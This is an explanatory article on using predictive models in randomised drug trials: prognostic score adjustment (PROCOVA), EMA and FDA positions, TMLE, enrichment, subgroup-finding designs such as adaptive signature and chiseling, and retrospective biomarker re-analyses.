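The 25% overstates what the model adds, because adjusting for ordinary covariates takes little effort and already provides part of that saving. Unlearn's *Response to EMA Qualification Advice List of Issues Dated 2 December 2021* (2021) gives the extra saving as 1 − (1 − B²)/(1 − A²), where B is the score's correlation with the outcome and A is the correlation for the covariates a statistician would have used anyway. If disease severity at entry correlates at 0.4 with the outcome, a score that correlates at 0.5 saves a further 11%.

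### Planning for disappointment

To guard against an optimistic forecast, Unlearn has sponsors multiply the forecast correlation by a deflation factor, λ, before they calculate the sample size. With λ = 0.9, the sponsor above would plan on a correlation of 0.45 and enrol about 320 patients. If the true correlation were 0.3, the power would be 75% instead of 72%.

Unlearn suggests a λ of about 0.95 if the model did similarly well on two or more independent datasets that resemble the planned trial, and 0.90 if there was only one. It advises against the method if there was none. Sponsors should also rerun the calculation with λ lowered by about 0.05 for each of three warning signs: a change in standard care, more missing data than before, or a score that includes traits that predict response to the drug. All three together would lower λ from 0.90 to 0.75 and the planned correlation to 0.375,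 which would still be too high if the actual correlation fell to 0.3.

EMA found no clear rationale for the 0.9 that Unlearn used in its example. It thinks checking how power changes under different assumptions is generally more informative, and that seems right. A protocol could state that 300 patients give 80% power at a correlation of 0.5, 75% at 0.4, 72% at 0.3 and 68% at zero.

### What EMA accepted and what it refused

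EMA's *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA)* (September 2022) accepted the method for the primary analysis of randomised phase 2 and 3 trials with continuous outcomes, such as blood pressure. EMA agreed that PROCOVA is a special case of analysis of covariance (ANCOVA), the standard regression with covariates, and has the same statistical properties. It also agreed that type I error control does not depend on which model the sponsor uses or how well the model performs. Sponsors may in principle use the prognostic score to justify enrolling fewer patients, provided that the sample size calculation allows for uncertainty and the trial is still large enough for its other purposes.

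EMA refused to qualify any procedure for building the model, because Unlearn had explored only a few settings and EMA could not foresee whether sponsors could forecast outcomes in every disease. It did not say how accurate such models are in general. It also excluded non-linear analyses and models in which the drug's effect varies with a covariate. EMA therefore accepted mostly long-established statistics and left each sponsor responsible for the machine learning.

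The opinion comes with conditions:

- The sponsor should justify an advantage over ordinary ANCOVA.
- The trial has to collect every input the model uses, and the protocol should say how to fill in missing ones without using anything measured after baseline.
- The correlation should come from patients who were not in the training data.
- The analyst should check whether a few patients with extreme scores are driving the result.

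Nine organisations and individuals commented on the draft. The International Society for Clinical Biostatistics wrote that it "reads like marketing" because it mixed Unlearn's claims with EMA's. In its *Submission of comments on Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA) with responses* (2022), EMA agreed to mark who wrote which part and added a statement that it did not mean to single out one method. Novartis pointed out that researchers had long adjusted for outside risk scores, for instance in a 2002 trial of a blood pressure drug.

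#### The simulations

Unlearn's evidence included simulations of a 500-patient trial, each repeated 10,000 times. The score came from a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, trained on simulated past patients. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated drug effect, so lower is better.

| Scenario | No adjustment | Ordinary covariates | Score alone | Score and covariates |
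|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariates affect the outcome linearly | 3.49 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Covariates affect the outcome non-linearly | 7.73 | 5.11 | 1.85 | 1.82 |
| Drug effect varies between patients | 5.54 | 2.98 | 2.32 | 2.19 |
| Past patients differ from trial patients | 7.65 | 5.00 | 6.79 | 4.86 |

The score did best where the relationship was non-linear, cutting the error by 64% compared with ordinary covariates. It added nothing where the relationship was linear. In the last scenario, the score alone did worse than ordinary covariates, although a perfect score would have reduced the error to 0.82. A sponsor who replaces the usual covariates with a score can therefore end up with a less precise trial, which is a good reason to use both.

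#### The Alzheimer's trial

Unlearn also re-analysed a finished trial of docosahexaenoic acid, an omega-3 fatty acid, in 402 people with Alzheimer's disease. It trained a random forest and a deep learning model on databases covering 6,919 patients, none of them from the trial. On 345 held-out patients, the models' scores had correlations of 0.36 and 0.43 with the main cognitive outcome.

The unadjusted estimate had a margin of error of ±2.03 points. The random forest narrowed it to ±1.96 and the deep learning model to ±1.88. The squared ratios of these margins to the unadjusted one imply variance reductions of about 7% and 14%, compared with the 13% and 18% predicted from the held-out correlations. A λ of 0.9 would have been about right for the deep learning model but too high for the random forest. With that λ, Unlearn calculated that the trial could have enrolled 361 patients using the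 random forest or 343 using the deep learning model, which is 10% or 15% fewer than the original 402. The original trial found no significant benefit, and neither did any re-analysis.

EMA regarded these results as supportive but objected that Unlearn had excluded patients who dropped out, which it would not accept in a real submission. *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (2026) reports similar figures from a re-analysis of AWARE, another Alzheimer's trial, where residual variance was 9% to 15% lower. In this disease, then, the method has reduced the number of patients needed by roughly 10%, far less than the 64% that Unlearn's documents mention for a correlation of 0.8.

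### The FDA's position

FDA's *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023) recommends adjusting for the covariates most strongly associated with the outcome, though it accepts an unadjusted analysis. Sponsors should specify the procedure before unblinding, and they may use earlier studies to form a prognostic index. A linear model gives a valid estimate of the average treatment effect even when it incorrectly describes the relationship between the covariates and the outcome.

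The guidance explicitly does not address machine learning methods for adjustment. Daniel Rubin, an FDA statistician speaking for himself, addressed part of this topic at a 2023 workshop. According to Rubin (2023), in *Adjusting for covariates in randomized clinical trials for drugs and biological products*, adjusting for an index that machine learning has built from outside studies keeps the valid inference of ordinary adjustment "even if the machine learning method is a 'black box'".

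Unlearn asked to enter an FDA pilot programme for novel drug development tools, but the agency declined because its existing guidance already covered PROCOVA. *US FDA comments on Unlearn's PROCOVA methodology* (Fisher, 2024), a post on the company's blog, reproduces the agency's comments. The FDA agreed with EMA that PROCOVA is a special case of ANCOVA. It added that PROCOVA "may or may not" be more precise than traditional ANCOVA, and that an unadjusted sample size calculation is usually good practice. A sponsor who follows that advice keeps all 400 patients in the example and gets about 90% power at a correlation of 0.5.

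#### When adjustment changes the verdict

Brandt (2023), a statistician at Germany's drug regulator, asked in the presentation *Covariate Adjustment* whether the regulator should approve a drug if the sponsor's only pivotal trial has a p-value of 0.01 with a black-box score in the analysis and 0.08 without it.

Adjusting for a predicted outcome can plausibly move a p-value from 0.08 to 0.01. If the score has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, adjustment reduces the standard error by 13%, which alone would lower the p-value to about 0.04. Reaching 0.01 also requires the estimate to rise by about half of the original standard error, which is a typical correction for such a score. If the sponsor locked the score and named the adjusted analysis as primary, the 0.01 is the valid result.

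The sponsor needs to prove that it chose the analysis before seeing the results. A sponsor who could run the analysis with and without the predicted outcomes and report the better result would have a type I error rate of about 3.7% instead of 2.5%, and having several scores to pick from would raise it further. MSD, a drug company, raised a similar worry in its comments to EMA. Brandt objected to proposals to keep the model confidential and give sponsors only the scores. Secrecy doesn't affect the error rate, but the objection seems right because outsiders need to be able to reproduce the result.

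### Learning from the trial's own data

A sponsor can also train the model on the trial itself. Targeted maximum likelihood estimation (TMLE) is one way to do this without relying on the model being correct. The analyst fits any model that predicts outcomes from treatment and baseline covariates, uses it to predict how every patient would do on the drug and on placebo, and then corrects the predictions using the real outcomes in each arm.

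Suppose a model predicts an average improvement of 18 points on the drug and 10 on placebo, an effect of 8. But patients who took the drug did 2 points worse than predicted on average, and patients on placebo did 1 point better. In its simplest form, the correction shifts the averages by these errors, to 16 and 11, so the estimated effect becomes 5. Because the correction removes the model's average error, a poor model again makes the estimate less precise but not invalid, at least in large samples. A model that memorised the outcomes would make the errors look too small, which cross-fitting guards against.

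Academic statisticians Kelly Van Lancker and Stijn Vansteelandt agreed in their comments to EMA that PROCOVA is valid but recommended against using it. They argued that, in large samples, historical data can't improve on a good analysis of the trial's own data without untestable assumptions, even when the historical dataset is bigger. They also noted that Unlearn had not simulated the more worrying case, in which patients with the same traits now have different outcomes because care has changed. EMA replied that a lack of evidence for a gain from historical data was not in itself a reason to prefer trial data alone, but agreed that comparing the two approaches would be valuable.

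The large-sample argument is weaker for small trials, where precision matters most. A trial with 100 patients is too small to train a flexible model well. A set of 20,000 historical records is large enough, but it helps only if the relationship between patient traits and outcomes has stayed roughly the same. Ratitch and Farjat (2025), two statisticians at Bayer, describe the same trade-off in *Acceptability of prognostic score covariate adjustment and Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimation*. Targeted maximum likelihood estimation (TMLE) needs no historical data and in theory reaches the best possible precision in large samples, but it is complex to carry out. Prognostic score adjustment is simple but loses efficiency when the historical patients differ from the new ones. They consider both methods underused.

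#### Fifty trials

Shao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *How should covariates be handled in randomized trials?*, compared the methods on data from 50 public trials with 29,094 participants. The data included 574 treatment-outcome pairs, 445 with continuous outcomes and 129 with yes-or-no outcomes. Adjustment of any kind reduced the variance by a median of 13.3% for continuous outcomes and 4.6% for yes-or-no outcomes.

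TMLE and a related method, debiased machine learning, did not improve on simple regression (ANCOVA). Their precision approached ANCOVA's in large trials and was generally lower in small ones. For yes-or-no outcomes, with all covariates included, the software failed to return a result in 4% of TMLE analyses, 12% of debiased machine learning analyses and none of the ANCOVA analyses. The failures usually occurred because the outcome was rare.

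In a supplementary test, Shao and colleagues ran TMLE with nine algorithms one at a time. Only three gave a positive median gain in precision: a penalised regression, a random forest, and BART, which sums many small decision trees. With the other six, the typical estimate was less precise than with no adjustment. The main analysis combined the three that improved precision with ordinary regression, so this selection somewhat favours its machine learning results.

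Among continuous outcomes that were not significant before adjustment, 17% became significant when ANCOVA used every available covariate, while 4% of the significant ones lost significance. With a small set of standard covariates, the figures were 6% and 2%. Part of the 17% may be spurious. One of the trials had 28 participants and 17 covariates, and the standard errors the study used can be inaccurate in samples that small.

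Shao and colleagues recommend ANCOVA with a few well-established covariates as the default, and their study supports this. It is weaker evidence against machine learning in general, because they left the algorithms at their default settings and trained them only on each trial's own patients. They therefore did not test scores from large historical datasets. Many of the trials also recorded only ten or twenty ordinary covariates, and a model that uses scans might have more information to predict from.

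### Where the method weakens

**Small trials.** The type I error guarantee holds for large samples. Unlearn first proposed a normal approximation for the p-value, but EMA asked for the t-distribution because phase 2 trials in particular may be small. Robust standard errors, which allow for a misspecified model, need a correction in small samples and may not be appropriate for them at all.

A model trained on control patients may predict outcomes better on placebo than on the drug. The residual variance then differs between the arms, and EMA warns that this can inflate the type I error if the arms also differ in size. The problem doesn't arise if the drug has no effect on any patient, because the predictions are then equally good in both arms. It does arise if the drug helps some patients and harms others so that the average effect is zero. Robust standard errors are the accepted remedy.

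Yes-or-no outcomes vary a lot by chance, even when each patient's probability is known exactly. In the original skin trial, 45% of mild cases and 15% of severe cases clear up. A model that always classified severity correctly would reduce the variance by only 11%.

Adding a covariate to a logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes, can also change the estimand. The model estimates an odds ratio, which is the odds of success on the drug divided by the odds on placebo. In an example from FDA, half of the patients have a biomarker, and 80% of them succeed on the drug against 33.3% on placebo. Among the rest, the figures are 25% and 4%. The odds ratio is 8.0 in each group but 4.8 for everyone together, although nothing is wrong with the trial. Brandt considers synthetic scores "currently not recommendable" in such models, because nobody can interpret an effect that is conditional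 on a score they don't understand.

FDA describes a way to avoid this. The analyst fits the logistic regression, uses it to predict every patient's probability of success under each treatment, averages the predictions for each treatment, and compares the averages. The result estimates the effect in the whole population, as an unadjusted analysis does, and the model only makes the estimate more precise.

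**Survival outcomes.** The hazard ratio, the usual measure in survival trials, can shift in the same way as the odds ratio. FDA points to adjusted methods that still estimate the whole-population effect, but EMA's opinion does not cover survival outcomes, so a sponsor would have to justify the approach to EMA separately.

The main regression gives an unbiased estimate for the whole trial but not for subgroups such as women or severe cases. Unlearn tells analysts to fit a separate regression within each subgroup. A sponsor also has to check that the smaller trial still has enough patients in the subgroups that matter.

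Better forecasts of skin improvement don't help a trial detect side effects. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 100, the chance of seeing at least one case is 87% with 200 people on the drug and 78% with 150. The sponsor could keep 200 on the drug by removing patients only from the placebo arm. At a correlation of 0.5, 200 patients on the drug and 120 on placebo give the same 80% power as 200 in each arm without the score. This reduces enrollment by 80 patients instead of 100, and more participants get the treatment they probably came for. But with fewer placebo patients, it is harder to tell whether the drug caused a headache, and the warning about standard errors applies because the arms are unequal.

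### Is "digital twin" a fair name?

Unlearn uses "digital twin" to mean its forecast of a participant's outcomes if they received the control treatment. Fisher defines the twin as a full probability distribution over those outcomes, and the prognostic score as the mean of that distribution. Other companies use "digital twin" loosely. Move the Needle's *Boehringer Ingelheim and Microsoft explore digital patient twins for drug trials* (2026) explains that it can simply mean a patient-specific prediction from measurements taken at entry.

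The name "twin" overstates how much this kind of covariate captures about a patient. The regression uses one number per patient, and in the Alzheimer's example the better model's score accounted for only about 18% of the variation in outcomes on held-out patients. A Framingham score, which forecasts heart disease from a few measurements, can play the same role in an analysis, and it isn't called a twin.

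The name "digital twins" also covers uses with very different risks. *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* sorts these uses into five levels and puts score adjustment at the first, as the most mature. At higher levels, twins can replace control patients. A reader who learns that EMA has accepted "digital twins" could easily think it has accepted those uses too. EMA's own term, "prognostic score adjustment", avoids this confusion.

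## Using a model to choose who enters a trial

A sponsor can also use a model's forecast before a trial starts to decide who enters. This is enrichment, which FDA's *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Determination of Effectiveness* (2019) defines as using any patient characteristic, chosen in advance, to select a population in which a drug effect, if there is one, is easier to detect. A model's score counts as such a characteristic. If the sponsor locks the model and applies it before random assignment, a bad score does not make an ineffective drug look effective. But the trial's result, though sound, may apply to patients whom doctors cannot identify or who differ from the ones they treat.

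### Forecasting the outcome or the benefit

Suppose a drug halves the risk of a heart attack in patients with a high model score, who make up a quarter of all patients. The score could be prognostic, meaning it forecasts the outcome regardless of treatment, or predictive, meaning it forecasts how much a patient benefits from the drug. The sample sizes below give 90% power at the one-sided 2.5% level.

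| Type of score | Patients | Heart attacks on placebo | Heart attacks on drug | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prognostic | High scorers | 10% | 5% | 1,160 |
| Prognostic | Low scorers | 1% | 0.5% | 12,500 |
| Prognostic | Everyone | 3.25% | 1.6% | 3,800 |
| Predictive | High scorers | 10% | 5% | 1,160 |
| Predictive | Low scorers | 10% | 10% | No effect to detect |
| Predictive | Everyone | 10% | 8.75% | 22,800 |

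A trial that enrolls only high scorers gives the same result whether the score is prognostic or predictive, so it cannot show which type the sponsor has. If the score is prognostic, doctors would prevent one heart attack for every 200 low scorers they treat, compared with one for every 20 high scorers. If it is predictive, treating low scorers would prevent no heart attacks.

The two scores also differ in how much they save. With the prognostic score, the sponsor has to screen about 4,600 people to find 1,160 high scorers, more than an unselected trial would enrol. Enrichment therefore saves money only if screening a person costs much less than following them for the whole trial. With the predictive score, an unselected trial would be about 20 times as large as the enriched one. FDA gives a ratio of 16 for a similar case, but only 2.6 if the patients who would be excluded get half the benefit.

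Some traits, such as the severity of heart failure, are both prognostic and predictive. An early trial of enalapril, a heart failure drug, enrolled only 253 very ill patients, and 44% of those on placebo died within six months. The drug reduced deaths by 40%. Later trials in less ill patients needed 2,000 to 4,000 people and showed a smaller relative benefit.

A prognostic model is usually easier to build, because records of patients on standard care are enough. A predictive model generally needs data from both arms of a randomised trial, since nobody can observe how the same patient would have done on the other treatment. A sponsor that trained its model on standard-care records and calls it predictive should explain where the evidence of extra benefit comes from.

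### A wrong model and a valid trial

Random assignment protects the type I error rate no matter which patients the model admits. FDA therefore says that selection rules fixed before a study generally do not compromise its statistical validity for the population studied.

A trial can give a valid result even when its rule for selecting patients rests on a mistaken theory. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, researchers gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress extra heartbeats, and randomised only the patients whose extra beats fell by at least 70%. They expected these patients to be the most likely to live longer, but the drugs more than doubled the death rate. FDA points out that the study design was not at fault. The randomised comparison showed that the theory behind the selection was wrong.

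Non-inferiority trials are an exception. Suppose an existing skin drug clears 40% of patients against 30% on placebo, and the sponsor of a new pill has to show only that it is less than 5 points worse than that drug. A model then admits patients in whom the existing drug clears only 32% and placebo still clears 30%. A new pill no better than placebo would be 2 points worse than the existing drug, and with 480 patients per arm it would pass about 17% of the time. The test is still correct about the 5-point margin, but staying within that margin no longer implies that the pill beats placebo. FDA therefore wants such trials to select patients much as the earlier trials of the existing drug did.

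The selection also has to come before random assignment. The Physicians' Health Study had volunteers take pills for 18 weeks before randomisation and excluded about a third of them, largely because they did not take the pills reliably. Among those it randomised, adherence was about 90% over five years. Removing the unreliable patients after assignment would not have been acceptable, because adherence is linked to outcome even among people taking placebo. A sponsor can use a model that predicts adherence to screen volunteers, but should not use it to drop patients from the analysis.

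### Whom the result applies to

The sponsor of the heart drug would report that the drug halves the risk of a heart attack, but if the score is predictive, the reduction across all patients is only an eighth. FDA wants sponsors to state in the study report what share of the screened patients passed the entry test and how the selection affects the expected response in the wider population.

A model can also exclude people for reasons that have little to do with the drug. If a sponsor trains it to find patients who finish trials, it may exclude the elderly and people with several illnesses, who often drop out. These people are often the ones who will take the drug once it is on sale. FDA doubts that other illnesses always make a drug's effect harder to measure, and advises sponsors to weigh the gain in statistical power against the information lost by excluding these patients.

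#### The threshold

Most models produce a continuous score, so the sponsor has to choose a cut-off. In the predictive example, suppose a lenient cut-off admits 80% of the responders and 20% of everyone else. The trial then needs to enroll about 4,000 patients, which means screening 11,500, and 57% of those enrolled are responders. Suppose a strict cut-off admits 50% of the responders and 5% of everyone else. The trial then needs to enroll about 2,100 patients, which means screening 12,900, and 77% of those enrolled are responders. However, the strict cut-off excludes half of the people the drug would help, and they may never receive it if the drug's label uses the trial's entry rule.

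The two trials have the same type I error, so the choice between them depends on costs and on what happens to the excluded patients. *Biomarker-Adaptive Threshold Design* (Jiang, Freidlin and Simon, 2007) describes a way to postpone that choice when researchers suspect a marker is useful but do not know its cut-off. The design combines a test in all patients with a search for the cut-off, and it must adjust statistically for that search.

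#### The people the model excludes

FDA encourages sponsors to enrol some patients without a predictive marker, unless earlier studies or a strong biological rationale make it clear that those patients will not respond. The melanoma drug vemurafenib had a strong rationale, since it targets a mutation that 40% to 60% of melanomas carry. In an early study, 11 of 16 patients with the mutation responded, compared with none of the 5 without it. The main trial then enrolled only patients with the mutation. Five patients are very little evidence, because a true response rate of 50% would produce no responses among five about 3% of the time. The case for excluding patients without the mutation therefore also depended on the biological rationale.

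An opaque model usually has no such biological rationale, so its sponsor has a weaker case for excluding low scorers. The sponsor can instead enrol both groups and randomise them separately, with enough high scorers for the main test and a smaller number of low scorers. The estimate for the low scorers will be rough. With 200 of them in each arm and a 10% event rate, the confidence interval is about ±6 points, too wide to distinguish no benefit from a benefit as large as the high scorers'. The low-scoring group could still reveal a very large effect that the model had missed.

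This evidence is needed more when patients can't tell whether a drug is helping them. If patients can feel whether a painkiller works, those who don't benefit will stop taking it. A patient taking a drug to prevent heart attacks has no such signal and may have side effects for years without benefiting.

### When the trial itself finds the subgroup

These guarantees do not automatically extend to a model that learns from the trial's own outcomes. In the simulated skin trial that kept only the disease-severity group with the better early results, the type I error rate rose to 4.2%. Combination tests and closed testing can control this error, but regulators also care about which populations the sponsor considered and why.

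The E20 draft from ICH covers trials that enrol everyone at first and may narrow to a subpopulation after an interim analysis. ICH would usually expect an exploratory trial to settle who should receive the drug. If a confirmatory trial does it instead, the sponsor should meet several conditions:

- It names the candidate populations in advance, along with the anticipated rule for choosing between them and the plan for analysing each one.
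- It has a sound scientific rationale, from earlier trials or biology, for expecting a meaningfully better balance of benefit and risk in the subpopulation.
- It justifies any threshold if the defining characteristic is not a simple yes or no.
- It plans to collect enough information on the complement, meaning everyone outside the subpopulation. It also states what result in the complement would support a claim for the whole population.
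- It has a plan for participants already in the trial who belong to a population that the trial stops enrolling.

The sponsor should also check how far choosing the better-looking population exaggerates the effect, as it would when choosing the better of two doses.

A locked model can meet these conditions. For example, the sponsor could define the candidate population as "patients who score above 0.6 on version 3 of the model" and justify the threshold from earlier trials. A model that identifies its subgroup during the trial cannot meet the first condition, because before the results are in, the sponsor can specify only the procedure for finding the population. The rationale is also weak, because it rests on the algorithm's output rather than on biology or an earlier trial.

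A sponsor can still do discovery in a confirmatory trial by leaving enrolment open to everyone and using the model only in the final analysis. On a plain reading, ICH's conditions for changing the trial population would not apply, because the design does not change. The sponsor still has to specify the whole procedure in advance and control the type I error.

### The adaptive signature design

Boris Freidlin and Richard Simon, statisticians at the US National Cancer Institute, proposed the adaptive signature design in 2005. Many cancer drugs help only some patients, and sponsors often lack a reliable test to identify them when the main trial begins. *Drug-Diagnostics Co-Development in Oncology* describes the design as "learn and confirm", with some patients used to train the model, others used to test it, and no change to the entry criteria. The design has been popular with methodologists,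 and a review, *Biomarker-Guided Adaptive Trial Designs in Phase II and Phase III*, found it in 30 of the papers it covered, or 28%.

Freidlin, Jiang and Simon (2010), in *The Cross-Validated Adaptive Signature Design*, describe the original adaptive signature design and improve on it. In the original design, with a two-sided type I error limit of 5%, the analyst first compares the arms among all patients at the 4% level. If that test succeeds, the trial supports the drug for everyone. If it fails, the analyst splits the patients into two groups. In the first group, an algorithm picks out, from thousands of genes, those whose activity seems to alter the drug's advantage, and labels a patient "sensitive" if enough of those genes predict a large benefit. The analyst then applies this signature to the second group and tests the drug in its sensitive patients at the 1% level. Because the two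 levels add up to 5%, the type I error stays within the limit however bad the signature is.

The drawback of splitting the sample is that each patient serves only one purpose. The improved design uses ten-fold cross-validation, which works like cross-fitting with ten parts, so every patient gets a label. The p-value comes from a permutation test, which resembles the re-randomisation test. The analyst shuffles the treatment labels many times and reruns the entire procedure after each shuffle, including the choice of the algorithm's settings.

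Freidlin and colleagues simulated trials of 400 patients with 10,000 genes, of which ten mattered. In every row, 25% of patients would respond even without the drug's benefit.

| Who benefits | Response with benefit | Power, ordinary trial | Power, original design | Power, cross-validated design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of patients | 90% | 30% | 61% | 91% |
| 10% of patients | 70% | 18% | 19% | 45% |
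| 40% of patients | 60% | 86% | 84% | 84% |
| Everyone | 35% | 58% | 53% | 55% |

The cross-validated design helps most when a few patients benefit a lot. If everyone benefits equally, both designs lose a few points of power because part of the allowed type I error goes to a subgroup test that finds nothing. When the drug had no effect, the simulated error rates were 3.8% for the original design and 4.8% for the cross-validated one. Each figure comes from only 1,000 simulated trials, but type I error control does not depend on the simulation.

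The permutation test's null hypothesis is that the drug makes no difference to anyone, so a small p-value is evidence that the drug has some effect, but it doesn't prove that every patient labelled sensitive benefits. The ten training rounds produce ten signatures, but doctors would use an eleventh, trained on all the patients, which nobody has tested on new patients.

The size of the benefit is also hard to estimate. In one simulation, the drug raised response by 49 points among new patients whom the final signature classified as sensitive. Scoring the signature on the patients used to train it gave an estimate of 69 points, and cross-validation gave 37. Underestimating the benefit is safer than overestimating it, but a regulator weighing a toxic drug would want a more accurate estimate.

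Freidlin and colleagues also applied the method to 124 breast cancer patients from a trial of two chemotherapy combinations. Tumours disappeared at similar rates on the two combinations, 45% and 42%. Among the 26 patients that the method selected, the rates were 83% and 29%, with a p-value of 0.006. The researchers say this result needs independent confirmation.

FDA's enrichment guidance describes this approach and does not reject it. FDA asks sponsors to be scrupulous about blinding, possibly by having an independent group run the marker analysis, and to discuss the approach thoroughly with the agency beforehand.

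### Chiseling

Splitting a trial wastes data, because the model stops learning as soon as testing begins. *Chiseling* (Cheng, Spector and Janson, 2025) describes a way for the model to keep learning. Suppose 1,000 patients have finished the skin trial. The computer reveals the results of 200 chosen at random, and a model trained on them predicts how much each of the other 800 gained from the drug. The analyst removes the patient with the lowest prediction, looks at that patient's result, retrains the model, and repeats. When the model no longer predicts a loss for any remaining patient, the analyst tests the drug in that group.

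Only patients outside the subgroup determined its boundary, so the results of the patients inside are as good as those of a fresh sample. The analyst can use any model, because poor forecasts produce a worse subgroup but don't raise the chance of a false claim.

If the first test fails, the analyst can cut further and test again, provided the tests share the error limit. If α₁, α₂, and so on are the levels of the tests, 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)… must not exceed that limit. Two tests at about 2.5% use up a limit of 5%. Each later test must also account for the earlier failures, which chiseling does by adjusting the threshold.

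The method limits the probability of reporting a subgroup whose average benefit is zero or negative. This is closer to what a regulator wants to know than whether the drug has any effect on anyone. For randomised trials, the guarantee holds in large samples. Cheng and colleagues simulated trials with a 5% limit and a drug that helped nobody, and found an error rate of essentially 5% with a penalised regression, a neural network and a random forest. This was true even when the smallest tested group had only 30 patients. When the drug helped some people, the error rate was at most 1%.

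Each subgroup's score was its size multiplied by its average benefit. In simulated trials with a varying share of responders, chiseling's best result was 20% to 59% higher than the next-best method's. In another simulation, with 1,000 patients of whom one in ten benefited, its score was double that of an ordinary test on all patients. If everyone benefits equally, the ordinary test is better, but an analyst can keep the loss small by reserving half the error limit for a test of the whole population.

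The real data in the chiseling paper come from a survey experiment, not a drug trial. The survey asked Americans about spending on either "welfare" or "assistance to the poor". The second wording raised support by about 35 percentage points overall. Chiseling found a subgroup, about 4% of the 36,501 responses, in which the difference was 50 points.

A sponsor would have other problems to solve. The theory assumes that patients are independent draws from one population, which is doubtful if patients become healthier during a two-year trial. The simulations used a one-sided limit of 5%, twice the usual 2.5%. The drug can also harm some people in a subgroup that benefits on average. The researchers say that estimating the size of the effect needs more work.

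The analyst can change the model or the direction of cutting at any point, which is the method's main attraction but may also be its biggest obstacle. The guarantee holds only if the analyst never sees results from inside the remaining group, and a regulator could not easily verify that. A sponsor could instead fix the algorithm and the random seed in advance and let a computer run the whole procedure. The sponsor could also restrict the cuts to simple ranges, such as ages 40 to 60 with severity above 12, so that doctors could judge whether the subgroup makes biological sense.

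### Models applied to finished trials

Developers more often apply a model to a trial that has already ended. The strength of the resulting evidence varies a lot, as three recent cases show.

The AMARANTH trial gave about 2,200 people with early Alzheimer's disease placebo or one of two doses of lanabecestat, a drug meant to reduce amyloid protein in the brain. It stopped early because the drug was unlikely to slow their decline. Vaghari and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2025) later sorted the participants with a model trained on a separate research cohort. The model used amyloid levels, a risk gene and the amount of grey matter in one brain region to predict how fast each person would decline. Among people it classed as slow progressors, those on the higher dose declined 46% more slowly than those on placebo, while fast progressors showed no significant benefit.

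The model's strengths are that it used only baseline data and was developed on other patients. But the re-analysis used a prognostic model to make a predictive claim about who benefits from treatment, and the researchers already knew that the trial had failed. With two doses, two groups of patients and several cognitive scales, a benefit could appear by chance in many comparisons. The re-analysis also proposes selecting slow progressors, whereas ordinary prognostic enrichment would favour fast progressors because they have more decline to prevent. A 46% reduction in a slow decline may be small in absolute terms.

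A re-analysis can't show what the researchers would have reported if the fast progressors had done better instead, so its p-value is hard to interpret. Researchers usually address this by running another trial. For example, two trials of isosorbide dinitrate and hydralazine, a drug combination for heart failure, had shown no overall benefit, but later analyses suggested a strong effect in Black patients. Researchers then ran a placebo-controlled trial in 1,050 self-identified Black patients, and its success led to the combination's approval for that group. The benefit in white patients seemed to be perhaps a third as large, and the FDA notes that confirming it would have taken 16,000 white patients.

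The evidence is stronger for a pathology model in prostate cancer, which Spratt and colleagues reported in *NEJM Evidence* in 2023. They wanted to identify which men having radiotherapy also need hormone therapy, which has unpleasant side effects. They trained the model on biopsy images and clinical data from randomised trials, locked it, and tested it on another trial, RTOG 9408, in which 1,594 men had received radiotherapy with or without four months of hormone therapy.

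The model classed 34% of the men as likely to benefit. In that group, hormone therapy reduced the risk of distant metastasis (hazard ratio 0.34, 95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.63). In the other men, the hazard ratio was 0.92 (0.59 to 1.43). The researchers tested directly whether the benefit differed between the groups and found that it did (p = 0.01). That test matters because a result can easily be significant in one group and not in the other when the true effects are the same.

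This is close to the best evidence a retrospective study can provide, since the men were randomised and the model was locked. Men classed as unlikely to benefit might still benefit, because the interval includes a 41% reduction in their risk. RTOG 9408 enrolled patients in the 1990s and early 2000s, when radiation doses were lower, so the benefit of adding hormone therapy may differ today.

The third model, AstraZeneca's software for measuring the protein TROP2, is now being used in new trials. TROPION-Lung01 compared datopotamab deruxtecan, which carries chemotherapy to cells with TROP2 on their surface, with standard chemotherapy in 604 lung cancer patients. Pathologists' ordinary scoring of TROP2 had not identified who would benefit. The software measures how much TROP2 is on each cell's membrane and how much is inside the cell. A tumour counts as positive if at least 75% of its cells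 have no more than 56% of their TROP2 on the membrane.

Garassino and colleagues presented the results at a lung cancer conference in 2024. In biomarker-positive patients, the hazard ratio for progression or death was 0.57, in favour of the new drug. In biomarker-negative patients it was 1.16, which if anything favours chemotherapy. The analysis was exploratory and covered only the 352 patients with usable samples, leaving out 42% of the trial. AstraZeneca has since built the score into new randomised trials, including TROPION-Lung10. Knowledge of the results does not influence patients' biomarker status in these trials, so they can confirm or refute the finding.

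### From trial selection to companion diagnostic

A companion diagnostic is a test that doctors need in order to use a particular drug safely and effectively, for example because the drug works only in patients the test identifies. When a trial enrols only marker-positive patients, FDA usually expects an approved or cleared test to be available with the drug, though it can make exceptions for a major advance in treatment. It does not expect one if doctors have to start treatment before the result arrives and would not change the treatment afterwards, as with some antibiotics. The TROP2 test is being developed as a companion diagnostic. In April 2025 FDA gave Roche's version a breakthrough device designation, which speeds up review but is not an approval.

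If no test selects the patients likely to benefit, a successful trial can lead to harm. The breast cancer drug trastuzumab acts on tumours that overproduce the protein HER2, about a quarter of breast cancers. It extended survival by about 5 months in patients with these tumours, but damaged some patients' hearts. In an unselected population, the average gain would have been under 2 months, and three quarters of the patients would have risked heart damage without benefit.

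Statistical models have previously been used to select first trial participants and then patients for treatment. To test whether tamoxifen could prevent breast cancer, researchers enrolled 13,000 women whom a risk calculator, the Gail model, had classed as high risk. Tamoxifen reduced invasive cancers by 44%, and the FDA approved it for women whom the same calculator classes as high risk. The Gail model uses a few facts that a doctor can type into a form, so clinics use the same version as the trial.

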